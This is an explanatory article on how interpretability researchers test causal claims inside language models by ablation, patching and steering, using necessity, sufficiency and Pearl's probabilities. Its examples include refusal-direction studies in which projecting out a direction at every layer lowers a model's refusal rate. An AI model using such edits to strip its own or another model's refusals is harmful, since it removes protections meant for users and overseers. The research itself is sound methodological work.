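# Bidirectional interventions as evidence for what causes a language model's behavior

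## How researchers change a model's internals and measure the effect

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next, one piece at a time. Its developers choose the architecture and the training data, but nobody writes the procedure by which the network answers a question or declines to answer it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such procedures from the network's internal numbers. Many of their findings are causal claims that some quantity inside the model brings about some behavior. They test these claims with interventions, which are deliberate changes to an internal state during a run while everything upstream stays the same.

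One such claim is that a particular direction inside a model makes it decline to answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied how Google's Gemma 2 models handle questions about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. When a model does not know the name, it either invents an answer or says it lacks the information. The researchers found a direction that is active on names the model does not recognize, such as a made-up player called Wilson Brown. When they artificially increased activity along this direction, the smallest Gemma 2 model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities.

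### Why a correlation is not enough

If the researchers had stopped before the last step, they would know only that the quantity is high when the model tends to decline. The quantity might cause the model to decline, or an obscure name might cause both separately. The quantity might also have no effect on what the model does next. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, an activation can hold information from earlier processing that no later computation reads.

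The usual correlational tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) draws a parallel with neuroscience, where researchers can decode the category of object a person is looking at from much of the visual system, yet only some of those regions predict how the person will categorize it. In language models, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that editing features a probe relied on changed the probe's prediction but not the model's behavior.

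Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked the same small Gemma model about real places and invented ones ("What is the capital of Norlandia?"). They computed a direction that separated the two kinds of question perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000 (0.5 is chance). Adding this direction produced fewer refusals and more fabrication, although it should have produced more refusals if detecting an invented place were the same as causing a refusal. The experiment covered only one model and 100 questions, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that a direction that tracks a behavior doesn't necessarily cause it.

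Researchers can test whether a quantity inside a model affects its behavior by changing that quantity and measuring the result. Neural networks are unusually well suited to this because they are, as Stanford AI Lab notes in an introduction to causal methods, closed and deterministic systems. An experimenter can stop a run at any point, overwrite any number, and let the rest of the computation proceed.

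### The residual stream, directions and latents

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream. In the small Gemma 2 model this vector has 2,304 numbers and passes through 26 layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both read the vector and add their output back to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, for a residual vector h:

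h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel. It is a convenient place to intervene because every later layer reads from it.

Researchers often look for concepts in the residual stream as directions, that is, as vectors in the same space. The commonest recipe is to subtract averages. Run the model on prompts that show the behavior and on prompts that do not, record the residual vector at a fixed token, average within each set, and take the difference:

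v = mean(h, behavior present) − mean(h, behavior absent)

Dividing v by its length gives a unit vector, and the dot product h·v measures how strongly an activation h points in that direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, built refusal directions from as few as 32 prompts of each kind. The method needs little data, but it picks up everything that differs between the two sets of prompts. Galeone and colleagues concluded that their backfiring direction had captured differences in how the prompts were built rather than the mechanism behind the behavior.

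Sparse autoencoders start without a behavior in mind. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. It encodes h into a long list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then decodes z back into an approximation ĥ:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A common training objective is ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second, weighted by λ, penalizes using many entries of z at once. Each entry of z is called a latent. Its activation measures how strongly it responds to a given token, and its decoder direction d is the vector it contributes to the reconstruction. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) searched the 2.1 million latents in a dictionary for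 OpenAI's GPT-4o. Dictionaries are also not unique. Zhao observes that if two features always occur together in the training data, reconstruction alone cannot separate them. A latent is therefore a candidate for a variable the model uses, and it needs testing like any other candidate.

Ferrando and colleagues studied a latent of this kind. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the cases in between. For every latent, they compared how often it fired on the last token of known and unknown names. They excluded latents that fired on more than 2% of random tokens, then picked the one whose worst score across the four entity types was best. This evidence is only correlational, and the correlation is not especially strong. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, measured an AUC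 of 0.745 for the unknown-entity latent on 800 held-out entities. Changing this mediocre detector still moved the behavior strongly, while changing the perfect detector in Galeone and colleagues' study moved it the wrong way. The two sets of numbers are not strictly comparable because the questions differ.

### Three families of edit

Ablation takes something out. In zero ablation the experimenter overwrites a component's output with zeros, and in mean ablation with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning to the network. Either way, everything the component carried on that input goes. Projection ablation is narrower and removes only the part of the activation that lies along a unit vector v:

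h ← h − (h·v)v

The dot product gives the strength along v, multiplying by v turns that strength back into a vector, and subtracting that vector leaves the rest of h unchanged. Joad and colleagues apply this edit at every layer so that later components can't add the direction back. However, *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) cautions that nothing guarantees the result is a meaningful activation, and reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense after the edit.

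Activation patching swaps something in. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt (the source run) and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt (the destination run) and overwrites one chosen activation with the saved one:

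h_destination ← h_source

If patching an activation from "The Louvre is in" into the Colosseum prompt moves the answer from Rome toward Paris, that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt names. What the experiment can detect depends on the source prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching from the Louvre prompt traces information about the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt traces information about the language.

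Patching can also test specific predictions. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one hidden state stores the sum of the first two. If so, copying that state from a run on 4, 5 and 6 into a run on 1, 3 and 5 should change the output from 9 to 14, because the network would then be adding 9 and 5.

An experimenter who cares about a single direction can copy only the strength along it. If q is the source run's value of h·v, the edit Che and Li use becomes, for a unit vector:

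h ← h + (q − h·v)v

Steering pushes. It adds a multiple of the direction, whatever the activation was beforehand:

h ← h + αv

A positive coefficient α moves the activations toward the concept, and a negative one moves them away from it. For a latent, the steering vector v is the decoder direction d. Values of α aren't directly comparable between models, because activations differ in scale. Joad and colleagues steered one Gemma model with α = 100 and a Llama model with α = 2.5. Ferrando and colleagues used values between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual vector at the layers they edited.

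A made-up example, with activations of two numbers instead of 2,304, shows how the edits differ. Let v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and suppose it represents "unknown entity". A question about a famous player gives the activation h = (2, 1), so its strength along v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. A question about an invented player gives h = (0, 5), with strength 4. The average of the two activations is (1, 3). The last column of the table shows the activation's strength along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to v and represents all the other information in the activation.

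| Edit to h = (2, 1) | Result | Strength along v | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Zero ablation | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | (1, 3) | 3 | −1 |
| Projection ablation | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1 |
| Patching the whole vector | (0, 5) | 4 | −3 |
| Patching only the strength along v | (3.2, 2.6) | 4 | 1 |
| Steering, α = 10 | (8, 9) | 12 | 1 |
| Steering, α = −10 | (−4, −7) | −8 | 1 |

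Zero ablation, mean ablation and whole-vector patching all change the last column, so a change in behavior after one of them may not be due to v. Mean ablation even raises the strength along v here, from 2 to 3, because this input started below the average. Steering doesn't change the last column, but it moves the strength to 12 or −8, whereas the two ordinary inputs gave 2 and 4.

### Scoring the behavior

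When the behavior is a choice between two words, such as Paris and Rome, the standard measure is the logit difference, logit(Paris) − logit(Rome). A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. Zhang and Nanda rescale the difference so that the unpatched destination run scores 0 and the source run scores 1. If the difference is −2 in the destination run, 4 in the source run and 1 after the patch, the patch has recovered (1 + 2)/(4 + 2), or half, of the gap.

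Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logits to probabilities because the same two-logit increase can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They also warn that a patch can improve the logit difference just by damaging the model. The damage brings the answers' logits closer together, which improves the difference if the wrong answer's logit was higher before the patch.

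To measure how often a model declines to answer, researchers let it write full replies and count the refusals, because a single token isn't enough to identify one. Ferrando and colleagues searched the replies for stock phrases. Che and Li had another language model sort replies into a fixed set of categories. They checked its labels against those of two human annotators on 574 replies and found a balanced accuracy of 0.94 (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on all other replies). For traits that come in degrees, such as flattery, graders often score each reply from 0 to 100.

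These scores mislead if the intervention has broken the model. A search for stock refusal phrases would count a garbled reply as a success for an edit meant to stop the model refusing. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, therefore graded coherence separately while steering two models toward and away from six personas. Coherence fell in both directions, and faster when they amplified a persona than when they suppressed it. Scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice knowledge test, changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent. A standard benchmark is therefore a poor substitute for grading the replies themselves. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) and *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) also report that text quality drops at large steering coefficients.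 Wang and colleagues use coherence to set the steering strength, choosing for each latent the strongest steering that keeps incoherent replies at or below 10%.

Researchers measure an intervention's effect against the baseline rate, which is how often the behavior occurs with no intervention. When Che and Li repeated the published steering on 400 questions about unknown entities, the model declined 79.0% of them, compared with 33.0% without steering, so the effect was 46 percentage points. The baseline also limits what an experiment can show, because a model that already refuses every prompt in a test set cannot be made to refuse more. Joad and colleagues therefore selected prompts so that the unedited model refused exactly half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones, which allowed the refusal rate to rise or fall.

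Researchers also compare the result with that of making the same edit using a control direction, a random or unrelated vector, since any large enough push might change what a model writes. Galeone and colleagues tried 100 random directions of matching size when testing whether Gemma wraps its data output in formatting marks. Their chosen direction removed the marks every time, and none of the random ones had any effect.

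If the model stays coherent after an edit, and the experimenter has a known baseline and a control, they can say that the edit changed the behavior. Ferrando and colleagues induced a behavior by increasing the unknown-entity latent, which made the model decline to answer more often. Another experiment could remove the latent's contribution on questions the model normally declines, to see whether that suppresses the behavior. Inducing the behavior tests whether the feature is enough to produce it, and suppressing it tests whether the behavior depends on the feature. The formulas don't guarantee that the two results will agree, which raises the question of whether a claim that a feature causes a behavior must show both.

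## Necessity and sufficiency inside a network

Researchers often call a feature sufficient for a behavior when editing the feature induces the behavior, and necessary when editing it suppresses the behavior. Both words have stricter meanings in logic, the philosophy of causation and statistics, and a result that supports a claim in one sense of the word may not support it in the others.

### From logical conditions to partial causes

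In logic, A is sufficient for P if P holds whenever A does, and A is necessary for P if P never holds without A. Features in language models rarely meet either condition. When Che and Li repeated the unknown-entity steering, the model still did not decline 21% of the questions, so raising the latent is not sufficient for declining in this sense. The latent is also not necessary if the model also declines for unrelated reasons, such as when a user asks for help with a crime.

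Everyday causes fail in the same way. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, describes investigators who blame a house fire on a short circuit. They know that the short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. They know that it was not sufficient, because nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. The short circuit was one indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough. Mackie's name for such a part is an INUS condition: an Insufficient but Necessary part of an Unnecessary but Sufficient condition. In symbols, the fire P breaks out exactly when

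(A and X) or Y

where A is the short circuit, X stands for everything else the short circuit needs, and Y stands for every other way the fire could start. For a model that declines a question, A might be a high value of the unknown-entity latent, X a prompt that asks for a fact about the entity, and Y all the model's other grounds for declining.

According to Mackie, a person who says that A caused P on some occasion usually implies that A was present along with the other conditions it needed to produce P, and that nothing else present would have produced P without A. On that occasion, removing A would have prevented P. Mackie sums this up, as an approximation, by saying that A was necessary and sufficient "in the circumstances". An interpretability experiment may be able to meet this weaker standard, but its result then holds only for the circumstances it covered. Mackie also notes that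 the question "What causes influenza?" can be about people in general, or about why only some people fall ill when the virus is already present. An experimenter settles the same ambiguity by choosing a set of prompts. A feature that separates refusals from answers among questions about invented basketball players may not separate them across all kinds of requests.

### Pearl's probabilities

The computer scientist Judea Pearl replaced these yes-or-no conditions with probabilities. Write x for "the feature is on" and x′ for "the feature is off", y for "the behavior occurs" and y′ for "it does not". Let y(x) mean that the behavior would occur if someone set the feature on, and y′(x′) that it would not occur if someone set the feature off. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, then define a probability of necessity (PN), a probability of sufficiency (PS), and a probability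 of both together (PNS):

PN = P( y′(x′) | x, y )

PS = P( y(x) | x′, y′ )

PNS = P( y(x) and y′(x′) )

The probability of necessity (PN) is the share of cases with both the feature and the behavior that would have lacked the behavior if the feature had been off. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of cases with neither that would have shown the behavior if the feature had been on. A court deciding whether smoking caused a smoker's cancer needs PN, while a health official who wants to know how dangerous smoking would be for healthy nonsmokers needs PS.

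All three definitions refer to what the same case would do under two settings, and nobody can observe one patient both as a smoker and as a nonsmoker. Tian and Pearl therefore work out what frequencies in a population reveal under two assumptions. Exogeneity means that the cases with the feature on and the cases with it off would respond alike, as they would if a coin flip had assigned the feature:

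P(y(x)) = P(y | x) and P(y(x′)) = P(y | x′)

Monotonicity means that turning the feature on never prevents the behavior in any case. When both assumptions hold, the frequencies determine all three quantities:

PNS = P(y | x) − P(y | x′)

PN = (P(y | x) − P(y | x′)) / P(y | x)

PS = (P(y | x) − P(y | x′)) / (1 − P(y | x′))

Suppose a behavior occurs on 95% of prompts with a feature on and 60% with it off, a difference of 0.35. The probability of necessity (PN) is 0.35/0.95, or about 0.37, and the probability of sufficiency (PS) is 0.35/0.40, or about 0.88. Turning the feature on would usually produce the behavior in cases where the behavior was absent, but most instances of the behavior with the feature on would have happened without it. If the rates were instead 40% and 5%, the difference would still be 0.35, but PN would be about 0.88 and PS about 0.37. Readers can't tell these two cases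 apart if a study reports only the difference.

Without monotonicity, the frequencies give only a range. Each prompt responds to the feature in one of four ways, and different mixtures of the four can produce the same frequencies. The table shows the two extremes for a set of 100 prompts. The behavior occurs on 95 of them when the feature is active and on 60 when it is inactive.

| How a prompt responds | Monotonicity holds | Opposite extreme |
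|---|---|---|
| Behavior occurs either way | 60 | 55 |
| Behavior occurs only with the feature on | 35 | 40 |
| Behavior occurs only with the feature off | 0 | 5 |
| Behavior never occurs | 5 | 0 |
| PN | 35/95 ≈ 0.37 | 40/95 ≈ 0.42 |
| PS | 35/40 ≈ 0.88 | 40/40 = 1.00 |

The range is narrow here because nearly all prompts produce the behavior with the feature on, so at most five can produce it only with the feature off. If the rates were 60% with the feature on and 40% with it off, PN could lie anywhere between 0.33 and 1. Monotonicity is also not a safe assumption about edits to a network. The direction that Galeone and colleagues expected to increase refusals reduced them on average, so it must have prevented some refusals.

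Exogeneity fails whenever a researcher simply sorts ordinary prompts by whether the feature happens to be on. The prompt sets the feature, and it can also influence the behavior by other routes. A harmful request may turn on a refusal feature while giving the model further grounds to refuse. If monotonicity still holds, Tian and Pearl can correct for this with a term that uses the result of an actual intervention:

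PN = (P(y | x) − P(y | x′)) / P(y | x) + (P(y | x′) − P(y(x′))) / P(x, y)

Suppose half the prompts turn the feature on naturally, and the natural rates are again 95% and 60%. The experimenter forces the feature off on every prompt, and the behavior occurs on 70% of them. The correction is (0.60 − 0.70)/0.475, or about −0.21, so PN falls from 0.37 to 0.16. Without the feature, the prompts that naturally turn it on would have produced the behavior 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the other prompts.

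Tian and Pearl list the assumptions behind their numbers. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked for similar lists in ten interpretability papers, including several of the field's best known. None had a section on the assumptions needed for its measurements to support a causal claim. Six partly discussed their assumptions, and four stated none. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so their count is not an estimate for the whole field.

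### Denoising and noising

Heimersheim and Nanda define necessity and sufficiency operationally for activation patching. They start with a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behavior, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and if the behavior returns, the activation was "sufficient to restore" it. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, and if the behavior disappears, the activation was "necessary to maintain" it. Denoising is therefore one way to induce a behavior, and noising is one way to suppress it. Both insert values that the model computed on a real prompt.

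They illustrate the difference with a small imaginary circuit. Components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output. Every component is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. C may need both inputs (an AND gate) or just one (an OR gate).

| A | B | C = A AND B | C = A OR B | How to reach this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Clean run, no edit |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Noise A in the clean run, or denoise B in the corrupted run |
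| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Noise B in the clean run, or denoise A in the corrupted run |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Corrupted run, no edit |

Noising A and denoising B lead to the same state. The experimenter reads the two results differently because one experiment started from the top row and the other from the bottom row.

With the AND gate, noising A takes C from 1 to 0, but denoising A leaves C at 0 because B is still off. Each input is necessary to maintain the behavior but not sufficient to restore it. With the OR gate, denoising A takes C from 0 to 1, but noising A leaves C at 1 because B is still on. Each input is sufficient but not necessary. (The paper's paragraph on the OR gate has "denoising" where it should have "noising"; the table gives the correct results.) A researcher therefore cannot infer sufficiency from necessity, or the reverse. Patching C succeeds in both directions with either gate.

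The OR gate is an example of what philosophers call overdetermination, in which several causes are present and each would have been enough on its own. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that researchers who rely on counterfactual edits will systematically miss such causes. Real models can contain them. For example, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) documents backup components that take over when an experimenter ablates the usual one.

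When a circuit combines an AND gate with an OR gate, as in Mackie's formula, a component can fail both the denoising and noising tests even though it is a working part of the circuit. Let C = (A AND X) OR Y, and suppose that the corrupted prompt switches off A, X and Y together. Denoising A gives (1 AND 0) OR 0, which is 0, so the behavior does not return. Noising A gives (0 AND 1) OR 1, which is 1, so the behavior does not disappear.

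If the two prompts are more closely matched, with X on and Y off in both, denoising A gives (1 AND 1) OR 0, which is 1, and noising A gives (0 AND 1) OR 0, which is 0. A now passes both tests, although the circuit is the same. These are the circumstances in which Mackie would say that A caused the behavior. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) accordingly treats necessity and sufficiency as relative to the interventions and contexts that an experimenter tested.

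Many components contribute by degrees, so an on-off gate describes them badly. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues add an ADDER gate, in which C is the sum of its inputs. Noising one input lowers the sum and denoising one raises it, so both experiments detect that input. They looked for all three gates in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on the task of completing sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with the right name. They labeled a connection between two components AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. Then they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's output changed.

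Removing a single OR connection had little effect, but this follows almost directly from the label, which marks connections that noising had missed. The other comparisons are stronger evidence. Removing a second AND connection added little to the effect of removing the first, as expected if the first removal had already disabled the gate. Removing two ADDER connections did substantially more damage than removing one. The labels depend on the threshold the researchers set for counting a change as an effect. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections look like AND connections, so Chen and colleagues kept the two sets about equal in size.

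### The Nobel Peace Prize circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda's longer example is a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer, L0H0, copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer, L1N42, responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". No other component contributes to the completion. The corrupted prompts consist of random English words.

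Noising one part at a time shows that every part is necessary: the embeddings of the two words (the model's initial vectors for them), the head's output and the neuron's output. Denoising one part at a time shows that only the neuron's output is sufficient. Restoring either the head's output or the embedding of "Peace" alone is not enough, because the neuron needs both, as in an AND gate.

Restoring the neuron's output works because the experimenter saved that value during the clean run, when the head and both embeddings were intact, so it already includes their contribution. A successful denoising result for a late component may therefore show only that the component lies downstream of all the earlier ones, and it does not show that the earlier ones are unimportant.

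The same asymmetry appears when the experimenter patches individual connections. Denoising two connections, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, is enough to restore "Prize". The head then passes its signal to the neuron without the experimenter patching the connection between them. But to keep "Prize" while noising everything else, the experimenter must leave three connections clean, those two and the one from the head to the neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the first set as a cross-section of the circuit and the second as the full circuit.

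### Installing a part and isolating a circuit

Researchers use "sufficient" to describe results from two kinds of experiment. In the denoising experiments above, they patch one component into a run and leave the rest of the model working. In the other kind, they keep a proposed circuit and ablate everything else. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of how a protein model predicts the start of a sequence, uses the second kind and calls it "causal sufficiency testing". The researchers set every component outside a chosen subset to zero and check whether the behavior survives. *Understanding AI from the Inside* pairs the second kind's definition with the first kind's test. It defines a component as sufficient if the behavior occurs when only that component is active, but it prescribes patching the component into a corrupted run, where everything else is active too.

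The two experiments can disagree in either direction. In the Nobel circuit, installing the neuron's clean output restores "Prize", but keeping only the neuron and ablating the head does not, because the neuron then has to compute its output from incomplete inputs. The opposite happens if a component D blocks the behavior, so that C = A AND NOT D, and D is on in the corrupted run. Ablating everything except A and the output component C sets D to zero, so the behavior occurs, but installing A in the corrupted run leaves D on, so the behavior does not occur. This could happen in a real model, since researchers have found attention heads that consistently work against the correct answer.

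For a feature such as the unknown-entity latent, sufficiency can only be tested by installing it, because a model with everything else ablated could not write a refusal or an answer. Such a feature is sufficient if adding it to a working model produces the behavior on a particular kind of prompt. Calling a circuit sufficient in isolation means claiming that it includes all the parts the task needs.

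Noising can also test sufficiency rather than necessity. A common version of the isolation test starts from the clean run and replaces every activation outside the circuit with its corrupted value. If the behavior survives, the experimenter concludes that the untouched circuit was sufficient. Chen and colleagues call this property faithfulness. They distinguish it from completeness, which they test by removing the circuit from the full model and checking whether performance collapses. A circuit that contains only one branch of an OR gate can be faithful, since that branch can produce the behavior alone, but it is incomplete because the model can still use the other branch after the experimenter removes the circuit.

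Steering studies sometimes use "necessary" and "sufficient" even more loosely. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) calls a set of features sufficient if activating it improves reasoning in a language with little training data, and necessary if suppressing it harms reasoning in a language with plenty. The paper says it does not mean these terms in the logical or counterfactual sense. This caveat is correct because the two tests use different languages, so passing both would not show that the features are sufficient and necessary for the same answers.

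### Averages and single prompts

Most intervention studies report an average over many prompts. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that an average cannot establish necessity. They rely on Pearl's causal ladder, which sorts questions into three levels. Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at the next. They illustrate the levels with refusal. At the level of association, a researcher asks whether certain activations predict that the model will refuse. At the level of intervention, the researcher asks whether overwriting those activations changes how often it refuses. At the level of counterfactuals, the researcher takes one prompt that got past the model's safeguards and asks whether a different activation would have made the model refuse it.

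Their argument about necessity has two parts. The first concerns what a typical patching experiment measures, namely that an edit to some components S shifts the average output over a set of prompts:

average of P(y | edit to S, prompt) ≠ average of P(y | prompt)

Necessity, as they define it, is a statement about a particular prompt x₀, that the output would have been different without S:

output(x₀ with S ablated) ≠ output(x₀)

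Pearl's procedure for answering a counterfactual question has three steps. Abduction infers the background conditions behind what actually happened, action makes the hypothetical change, and prediction works out the result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that standard activation patching performs only the action step, because it lacks the structural model (a specification of how each variable depends on the others) that abduction and prediction require.

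The first part is correct, and the table of 100 prompts shows why. Both columns have the same average effect, but the feature is necessary for the behavior on 35 prompts in one and on 40 in the other. In a more extreme case, an ablation that stops a behavior on ten prompts and starts it on ten others has an average effect of zero, even though the feature was necessary on the first ten.

The second part is much weaker for a neural network than for a patient. The researcher has the network's weights, which specify how every internal number depends on the others. The network is also deterministic, and its only outside input is the prompt, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out. Abduction is trivial because the researcher knows the prompt and has no hidden background conditions to infer. Prediction consists of running the network again. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) carries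 out Pearl's three steps on simple networks in much this way, by changing the input and passing it through the unchanged network.

A researcher can therefore measure PN directly by taking every prompt on which the feature is naturally on and the behavior occurs, rerunning each one with the feature off, and counting how often the behavior disappears. To measure PS, the researcher takes the prompts with neither the feature nor the behavior, turns the feature on, and counts how often the behavior appears. Neither measurement requires exogeneity or monotonicity, because the researcher observes what happens on each prompt both with the feature on and with it off. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) makes the same distinction for its own version of PNS, which it computes by intervening on a model rather than by inferring unobserved outcomes from data.

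Joshi and colleagues do not rule this out. Their open questions include when activation patching coincides with a true counterfactual, and they recommend running both denoising and noising as a practical step toward establishing necessity. Part of their objection still applies even if the experimenter runs every prompt twice, because a paper that publishes only the two average rates leaves out the paired results for each prompt, which would answer the question. Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence. They call these potential gaps, because a verb such as "encodes" may be only a convention of the field.

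A rerun also tests only the edit that the researcher made. "Without the feature" could mean a strength of zero, the average strength, or the strength on some other prompt, and the behavior might survive one of these edits and not another. Researchers cannot determine from the weights which edit counts as the feature's absence, or whether the direction corresponds to the concept they named it after. The rerun shows what would have happened if these numbers had been different. To infer what would have happened without "recognizing an unknown entity", researchers need the further premise that the numbers represent that recognition.

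### When the model samples its replies

Reruns are more complicated when the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, as deployed chatbots usually do. The same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next, even without an edit. Researchers can avoid this by always taking the most probable token. Otherwise they must decide how to treat the randomness in the hypothetical run.

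Suppose that on one prompt the model declines in 95% of samples with the feature on and in 60% with it off. In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) study systems whose randomness has no hidden cause, so the hypothetical run gets a fresh random draw. If there are no hidden variables, PN is the chance that the model doesn't decline with the feature off, P(y′ | x′) = 0.40, and PS is the chance that it declines with the feature on, P(y | x) = 0.95.

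*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) keeps the random draw instead. It treats sampling as adding a random number to each token's logit and choosing the token with the highest total, and it reuses the same random numbers after the edit. If the model chooses between only two tokens, one for declining and one for answering, every draw that makes it decline with the feature off also makes it decline with the feature on. Monotonicity is then guaranteed, and PN and PS return to 0.37 and 0.88. It is not guaranteed for longer replies, because once the two texts differ by a token, the model is continuing from different words.

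Fresh draws give a probability of necessity (PN) of 0.40 and shared draws give 0.37, although both methods use the same model, edit and observed frequencies. The gap widens when the feature has less effect. If the model declined in 60% of samples whether the feature was on or off, fresh draws would still give a PN of 0.40, while shared draws would give zero. Shared draws are therefore the better choice for a claim that the feature was responsible for a particular refusal, since fresh draws would give a positive PN to a feature with no effect.

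## What the bidirectional standard requires and the argument for it

Many claims that a feature causes a behavior rest on only one kind of experiment. The researcher either raises the feature and the behavior appears, or removes the feature and the behavior disappears. The bidirectional standard requires showing that one intervention on the feature induces the behavior where it was absent, and that another intervention on the same feature suppresses the same behavior where it was present.

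### The requirement in detail

The experimenter settles the feature, the behavior and the inputs before running anything. The feature is a particular vector or latent, at stated layers and tokens. The behavior is a yes-or-no score for each reply. The inputs form two sets: X₀, on which the unedited model rarely shows the behavior, and X₁, on which it usually does. The two results are then:

induction = rate on X₀ with the feature raised − rate on X₀ with no edit

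suppression = rate on X₁ with no edit − rate on X₁ with the feature removed

Suppose that raising a feature increases the rate of the behavior on X₀ from 5% to 60%, and removing it lowers the rate on X₁ from 90% to 85%. Induction is 55 percentage points and suppression is 5. Both are positive, but the model would have produced nearly all of the behavior on X₁ without the feature. The standard sets no minimum size, so a study should report both effect sizes. In the simplest case, where the behavior and the feature are both absent throughout X₀ and both present throughout X₁, induction and suppression are Tian and Pearl's probabilities of sufficiency and necessity, respectively.

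Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, state the requirement explicitly. If a single direction reliably mediates a behavior, they write, adding it should induce or amplify the behavior, and projecting it out should suppress it. They use separate prompts for the two tests and score them as follows, where M is 1 if a reply shows the behavior and Q is 1 if the reply is coherent:

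score for adding = average of M × Q, on prompts that don't normally elicit the behavior

score for ablating = average of (1 − M) × Q, on prompts that do

A garbled reply scores zero on both tests, so an edit can't pass the suppression test by breaking the model. The scores don't subtract the baseline, so if the unedited model already fails to show the behavior on a tenth of the second set, an edit with no effect still scores about 0.1. Studies of refusal, including this one, have run both tests.

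Other recent works include the same pair of tests in longer lists. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends tests of necessity, sufficiency and specificity, with random components of the same size as a comparison. Its necessity score is the share of performance that an ablation destroys:

necessity = 1 − (score with the component ablated) / (score with no edit)

A drop from 80% to 20% gives 0.75, which would mean little if ablating random components gave 0.70. The survey lists necessity and sufficiency among the priorities for sparse autoencoder latents and circuits, but only efficacy, specificity and side effects for steering vectors. This difference makes sense because controlling a model takes only one edit that works, while showing which variables the model itself uses requires more than that. The survey also acknowledges that strict necessity and sufficiency are often hard to achieve,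 since many behaviors depend on distributed representations and redundant pathways.

Researchers often fall short of these recommendations, in ways that differ by subfield. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens*, part of a website that sets out criteria for claims about neural networks, says that most papers in mechanistic interpretability report only ablation. Wang, Miehling and colleagues say that many steering studies mainly evaluate addition. Both can be right, because researchers tend to run the experiment that suits their purpose. Those who study circuits usually start from a behavior the model already shows and remove parts of the model, while those who study steering usually want to produce a behavior.

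### Designs that resemble it

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with both positive and negative coefficients on the same questions. The experiments covered seven behaviors, including hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever view the user has stated). Each question offered two answers, one of which matched the behavior, and the score was the probability of the matching answer. Using both signs looks like a bidirectional test, but no experiment removed the steering direction.

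If the coefficient α is small, the second sign adds almost nothing. A smooth score f then changes nearly in proportion to α. Writing g for the slope of f along the direction v:

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + αg

f(h − αv) ≈ f(h) − αg

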